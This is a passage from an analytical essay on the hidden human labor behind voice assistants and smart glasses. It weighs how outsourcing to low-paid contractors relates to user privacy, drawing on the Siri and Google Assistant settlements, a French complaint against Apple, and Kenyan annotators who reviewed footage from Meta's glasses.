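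Route Fifty's *People Are Starting to Realize How Voice Assistants Actually Work* (2019) blamed this secrecy for turning even basic information about AI products into a scandal. According to Graham and Ferrari's summary of another chapter in the book, by Jathan Sadowski, entrepreneurs hide human labor behind a façade of automation to attract venture capital. Amazon and Apple hardly needed venture capital in 2019, but they too were selling a product that seemed to work without human help.

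If secrecy is the common cause, a company could tell users the truth, ask for their consent and still pay the listeners badly. Google more or less showed this when it promised to ask for consent but announced no change for the listeners. Privacy and working conditions can therefore change independently, and one can even improve while the other worsens, as happened in Cork. This counts against reading the image of the coin to mean that fixing one fixes the other.

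In his interview, Casilli says that digital work is invisible partly because companies have outsourced it to countries far from their Western customers. On this view, outsourcing helps produce secrecy, so secrecy isn't an independent cause. A customer in Lyon is unlikely to meet the person who transcribes her recordings, and a contractor's name on the payslip makes the client harder to identify. This seems true, but the unmarked office in Bucharest was Amazon's own, so a company can also hide its listeners without a contractor.

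### Workers as a supposed threat

Discussions of outsourcing and privacy can easily portray foreign workers as untrustworthy. DW's headline about the Polish workers did this, and it didn't mention that Amazon had arranged the listening. Users learned that people were hearing their recordings in large part because contractors spoke about Siri and Google Assistant. The recordings could also distress the workers who had to listen to them.

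Tubaro and Casilli's other work, in which J. herself objects to the leaks, gives little support for blaming the workers. Casilli holds companies responsible, and told Leiderfarb that robots are "a pretext used by corporate actors" to erode workers' social rights. But a company could interpret the link between privacy and outsourcing in a way that Tubaro and Casilli would presumably dislike, by accepting that contractors are a privacy risk and responding with cameras, confiscated phones and stricter agreements. This would make the job worse and make it harder for the next worker to disclose anything.

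### What the authors want changed

In the same interview, Casilli complains that governments regulate AI once it exists but not how companies produce it. He wants rules that work in both rich and poor countries. Among other things, he says, these would have to settle whether a German company that recruits micro-workers in the Philippines owes them the German or the Filipino minimum wage, which court hears a dispute, and whose law applies if the workers strike. He doesn't answer these questions, but he insists that human rights and safety need protection along the whole supply chain. His HUSH project also set out to write guidelines on working conditions for managers and policymakers, according to ANR.

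These are mostly labor proposals. If the company in the invented example had to pay $15 an hour everywhere, it would lose the $100,000, which was one reason to send recordings abroad. Listeners might stay longer, so fewer people would pass through the job. But the company would still need people to listen, and paying them more would not inform a user who had never agreed to it. Users would need a rule about consent, and listeners would need a rule that let them report accidental recordings without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

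## Later legal cases and field research that test the argument

### Le Bonniec's complaint in France

Thomas le Bonniec, one of the graders GlobeTech recruited in Cork, took his account of the work to the authorities. According to Novyny.LIVE's *Apple faces French investigation over Siri user privacy breach*, he first went, unsuccessfully, to the French and Irish data protection regulators. The Irish regulator, which takes the lead on Apple as it does on Google, closed the case in 2022 without opening an investigation.

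On February 13, 2025, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organization, used his evidence in a complaint to the Paris prosecutor. The complaint accused Apple of violating privacy, processing personal data unlawfully and deceiving consumers, as TechRadar's *Did Siri break the law?* reports. Prosecutors confirmed in October that they were investigating, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Apple's Siri following complaint* (2025). They gave the case to a national police office for cybercrime. It is unclear how far the investigation has progressed since then.

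Le Bonniec listened to thousands of recordings and warned that they could identify users, according to a Politico account quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. Another former GlobeTech employee had called the users anonymous, but speakers can reveal who they are, as some did on Google's recordings. Le Bonniec also wants investigators to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014, SC Media reports. That number would be more informative than the percentages the companies gave in 2019, because 0.2 percent of an unknown total could be almost any number.

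Apple replied that it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles" and has never sold the data. That may well be true, but it answers a charge about advertising, whereas Le Bonniec objects that he heard people who didn't know he was listening.

All three accusations concern users, and none involves GlobeTech's short contracts or the week's pay it gave departing graders. But the prosecutors have something to investigate largely because a former worker was willing to talk. Anything that makes listeners afraid to speak therefore also affects what the authorities can learn about privacy.

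### What Apple and Google paid, and to whom

The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. Apple*, a 2019 class action, complained that Siri recorded people who had not said "Hey, Siri" or pressed a button. They also said they had not known that humans would hear the recordings, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Apple agreed to pay $95 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

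Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to the settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc.* on September 22, 2025. His order covers people in the United States who owned or bought a device with Siri and whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with third parties, because of an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

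Each person could claim up to $20 a device for as many as five devices. Payments came to about $8.02 a device, and the total payout was about two thirds of the fund, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. These figures imply claims for nearly eight million devices. They don't measure how many clips graders heard, because owners who noticed Siri coming on by accident could not know whether anybody listened afterward.

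According to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, Apple also promised to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining how to opt in to "Improve Siri" and what data it stores from people who do. The deletion may have changed little if Apple had kept to the 24-month retention limit it had in 2020.

Google's case followed a similar course about a year later. Users alleged that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations after accidental activations, which the plaintiffs called "false accepts", and that they then received targeted advertising. The plaintiffs also claimed that outside vendors had reviewed some of the recordings, according to Open Class Actions' *$68M Google Device Privacy Class Action Settlement*. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million, according to Insurance Journal's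 *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in March 2026, and the final hearing was due on October 1, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026). In late September there was still no payment date. Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, gives the administrator's preliminary estimate as $32 to $80 a device, four to ten times what Apple's customers got.

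Google's settlement covers more of the people a microphone can pick up than Apple's, which covers only owners and buyers. According to *$68M Google Assistant Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*, Google's has one group for people who bought its devices and another for people whose communications Google recorded and may have disclosed to a third party. The second group includes members of a user's household but would exclude a visitor who had never used the assistant.

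Apple's order contains nothing about the listeners' pay, contracts or training, and the reported terms of Google's settlement provide only for buyers and people who were recorded. Under the definition in Apple's settlement, outsourcing made no difference to who qualified, because it was enough that Apple had obtained the recording, whoever listened to it. The $95 million settlement covers ten years, so it comes to a little over $9 million a year, comparable to the $7.5 million that a company would save in the invented example of a site the size of Cork. A bill of that size might encourage a company to make fewer accidental recordings, but it gives the company no reason to bring the listening in-house.

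Google's definition comes closer to Tubaro and Casilli's subject because the harm includes disclosure to a third party. But a vendor is a third party regardless of whether it pays its staff $2 or $40 an hour.

### Footage from Meta's glasses

The connection between privacy and cheap labor is much easier to see in Nairobi. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) quotes an investigation by Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom, which the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published in late February 2026. The reporters spoke to people who labeled recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. Sama, an outsourcing company working for Meta, employed them.

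The workers described seeing people use the toilet, undress and engage in sexual activity, as well as credit card details, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). One worker thought the people in such clips didn't know the camera was on, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* reports that the contractors also reviewed audio, so part of their work was the same as that of the human listeners behind voice assistants.

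Meta said that it sometimes used contractors to review content people shared with its AI, and that its privacy policy disclosed this. Its terms mention review that is "automated or manual (human)", according to Business Standard (2026). Meta thus told users more than Amazon, Google or Apple did before 2019, but the disclosure is easy to miss and does not help someone standing in front of the glasses.

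Accounts differ on how much choice the wearer has. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, whereas The Decoder reported that users could not turn the processing off. Both may be describing the same arrangement, in which wearers agree to the processing by using the AI features and can avoid it only by giving them up.

#### What changes with video and distance

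Video is harder to anonymize than sound. A company can replace the account name on an audio recording with a number, although the speaker may still say something revealing. A video may show a face, a bank card and the inside of a house at once. Meta had measures to anonymize the footage, but workers said these often failed, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Even software that blurs a face in 99 percent of frames would leave it clearly visible to the annotator in three of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second.

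The camera in smart glasses also usually points away from the wearer, so it mostly records other people, and the wearer can't consent for them. A smart speaker records visitors only occasionally.

Language also matters less in labeling video, because almost anyone can draw a box around a sofa, whatever language they speak. It is therefore much less of an obstacle to moving the work to lower-wage countries, at least for clips in which the speech is unimportant.

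The savings can be large. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* puts pay for the content moderators Sama employed in Nairobi until 2023 at as little as $1.50 an hour, about an eighth of what Microsoft's contractors reportedly earned for work on Cortana. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. Both figures are for moderation, so they are only a rough guide to what the glasses annotators earned. The Next Web adds that annotation paid better than most alternatives in the area.

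The Next Web also describes data protection enforcement in Kenya as weaker than in the countries where Meta sells the glasses. If so, Meta could have benefited from both lower wages and weaker enforcement, a combination Amazon did not have when it used Polish workers for German recordings. However, there is no evidence that Meta chose Nairobi because of its regulators, and the low cost of labor is enough to explain the choice.

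#### The loss of the contract

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On April 16, Sama issued layoff notices affecting 1,108 people, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said nobody had told it of any failing. Naftali Wambalo, a cofounder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing workers for speaking out.

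The timing fits Wambalo's accusation, but it also fits a company cutting ties with a contractor that had become an embarrassment. Meta's motive may not matter much to the next annotator who sees something alarming. In both Cork and Nairobi, large numbers of workers lost their jobs soon after colleagues spoke to reporters. This supports a version of the argument in which low job security damages privacy by discouraging disclosure. It is weaker support for the idea that contractors are careless with recordings, since the Swedish story came from workers' accounts and not from clips leaked through carelessness.

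In November, Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported on in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Workers with claims against the company may now struggle to collect unless they can also hold Meta responsible.

#### Two sets of complaints

Before the issue of the glasses arose, Meta and Sama were already in a Kenyan court in a labor dispute over the treatment of Facebook moderators. According to the Associated Press, about 200 moderators sued in 2023 over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support, and moderators were seeking $1.6 billion in a case that was still going on in April 2026.

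The American lawsuit over the glasses, which began in March 2026 in a federal court in California, is about privacy. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) describes the central allegation that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them. Meta disputes the allegations. On August 31 the plaintiffs expanded the case to people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in recordings. Their amended complaint describes the annotators as "persons overseas" who inspect the recordings. It presents this inspection as part of the harm and does not count the annotators among the people harmed.

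One petition covers both subjects. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group led by the human rights lawyer Mercy Mutemi, asked the country's data protection commissioner to investigate the glasses. BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* reports that the petition followed accounts of private recordings reaching Kenyan workers, who found the job traumatizing. The petition is very close to the chapter's approach, because the same clip violates the privacy of the person in it and harms the worker who has to watch it.

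Tongola (2026) reports in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* that the commissioner's office confirmed on March 31 that it had begun an investigation. The office said it was investigating the processing of personal information, particularly for training AI, and promised to publish its findings. Even if it finds against Meta, a data protection investigation is unlikely to improve workers' pay.

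European regulators have concentrated on the people being filmed by smart glasses. Britain's regulator wrote to Meta for information. Rijo (2026) reports in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* that the Hamburg regulator, which had confronted Google in 2019, concluded that neither consent nor "legitimate interest" could justify training AI on the data. Under EU data protection law, legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without asking if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Rijo (2026) also reports, in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a statement in October that manufacturers cannot leave it to wearers to warn bystanders.

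Soares (2026), however, reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states are backing changes that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove the unconditional right to object. If the changes pass, companies could more easily collect the kind of footage that annotators in places like Nairobi label.

### Human review of newer assistants

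Assistants now run on large language models, programs that learn to write and converse from huge amounts of text, but people still check what users say to the assistants. The best evidence that they check audio is that contractors in Kenya reviewed audio from the glasses, which run Meta AI. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contractors also read conversations with Meta's chatbots and told reporters that users gave away private details, including their real names.

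According to a comparison by UploadVR, Apple has people review Siri conversations only if the user opts in, Google lets Gemini users opt out, and Meta AI offers neither choice. Google's rule seems weaker than its 2019 promise that reviewers would hear recordings only from users who had confirmed the audio setting. But the two may not cover the same material, since reviewers of Gemini conversations could be reading text without hearing the user's voice.

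Tubaro and colleagues predicted in 2020 that AI products would always need people to verify them. That has held so far, even though the technology has changed completely. But the companies could be sampling far fewer recordings than they did in 2019.

### What the later fieldwork measures

Casilli and his colleagues have meanwhile gathered much more evidence about data workers. In August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, he described six years of surveys, interviews and observation covering more than 4,000 workers in more than 30 countries, including Venezuela, Kenya and Madagascar. This evidence is far broader than the French study that included J., but the workers come from several projects and are not a random sample of the world's data workers.

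The team found such workers in the United States and Europe too. Casilli says the work appeals more to people in poorer countries because it pays so little. Some of the people he met earned a few cents. In Venezuela, even a few dollars could be attractive because the local currency was losing value daily. At one company in Madagascar, workers received sugar, rice and beans, and a display at the entrance showed how much food each level of performance would earn.

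Casilli attributes the shocking food payments to "at least one" company, so they don't indicate what is normal. He didn't give an average wage, and his figures for the size of the workforce are loose. He suggested about 160 million people worldwide in 2021 and more since, and he distrusted a World Bank range of a little over 100 million to about 400 million. These totals cover many kinds of online tasks, from describing images to transcribing sentences, so they can't be used to estimate how many people listen to voice assistant recordings.

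The findings do support the labor half of the argument, since they show companies getting data work done cheaply in many countries.

Users' privacy does not come up in the interview. Casilli gave no figures on how often workers see names or faces, recognize someone, or come across a recording that should not exist. Researchers could survey workers about all of these and compare the answers of employees and contractors, which would help fill the biggest gap in the case against outsourcing.

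He said companies use confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, keep the workforce hidden, and stop workers from coordinating their answers, which also keeps them from organizing. He did not mention protecting the people in the data, the purpose Microsoft had emphasized when it defended its contractors' agreements in 2019.

Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya who appears in a documentary that Casilli co-wrote, had to review violent material and is still in therapy for its effects. She believes she could go to jail for more than ten years if she named her clients, because of the agreement she signed.
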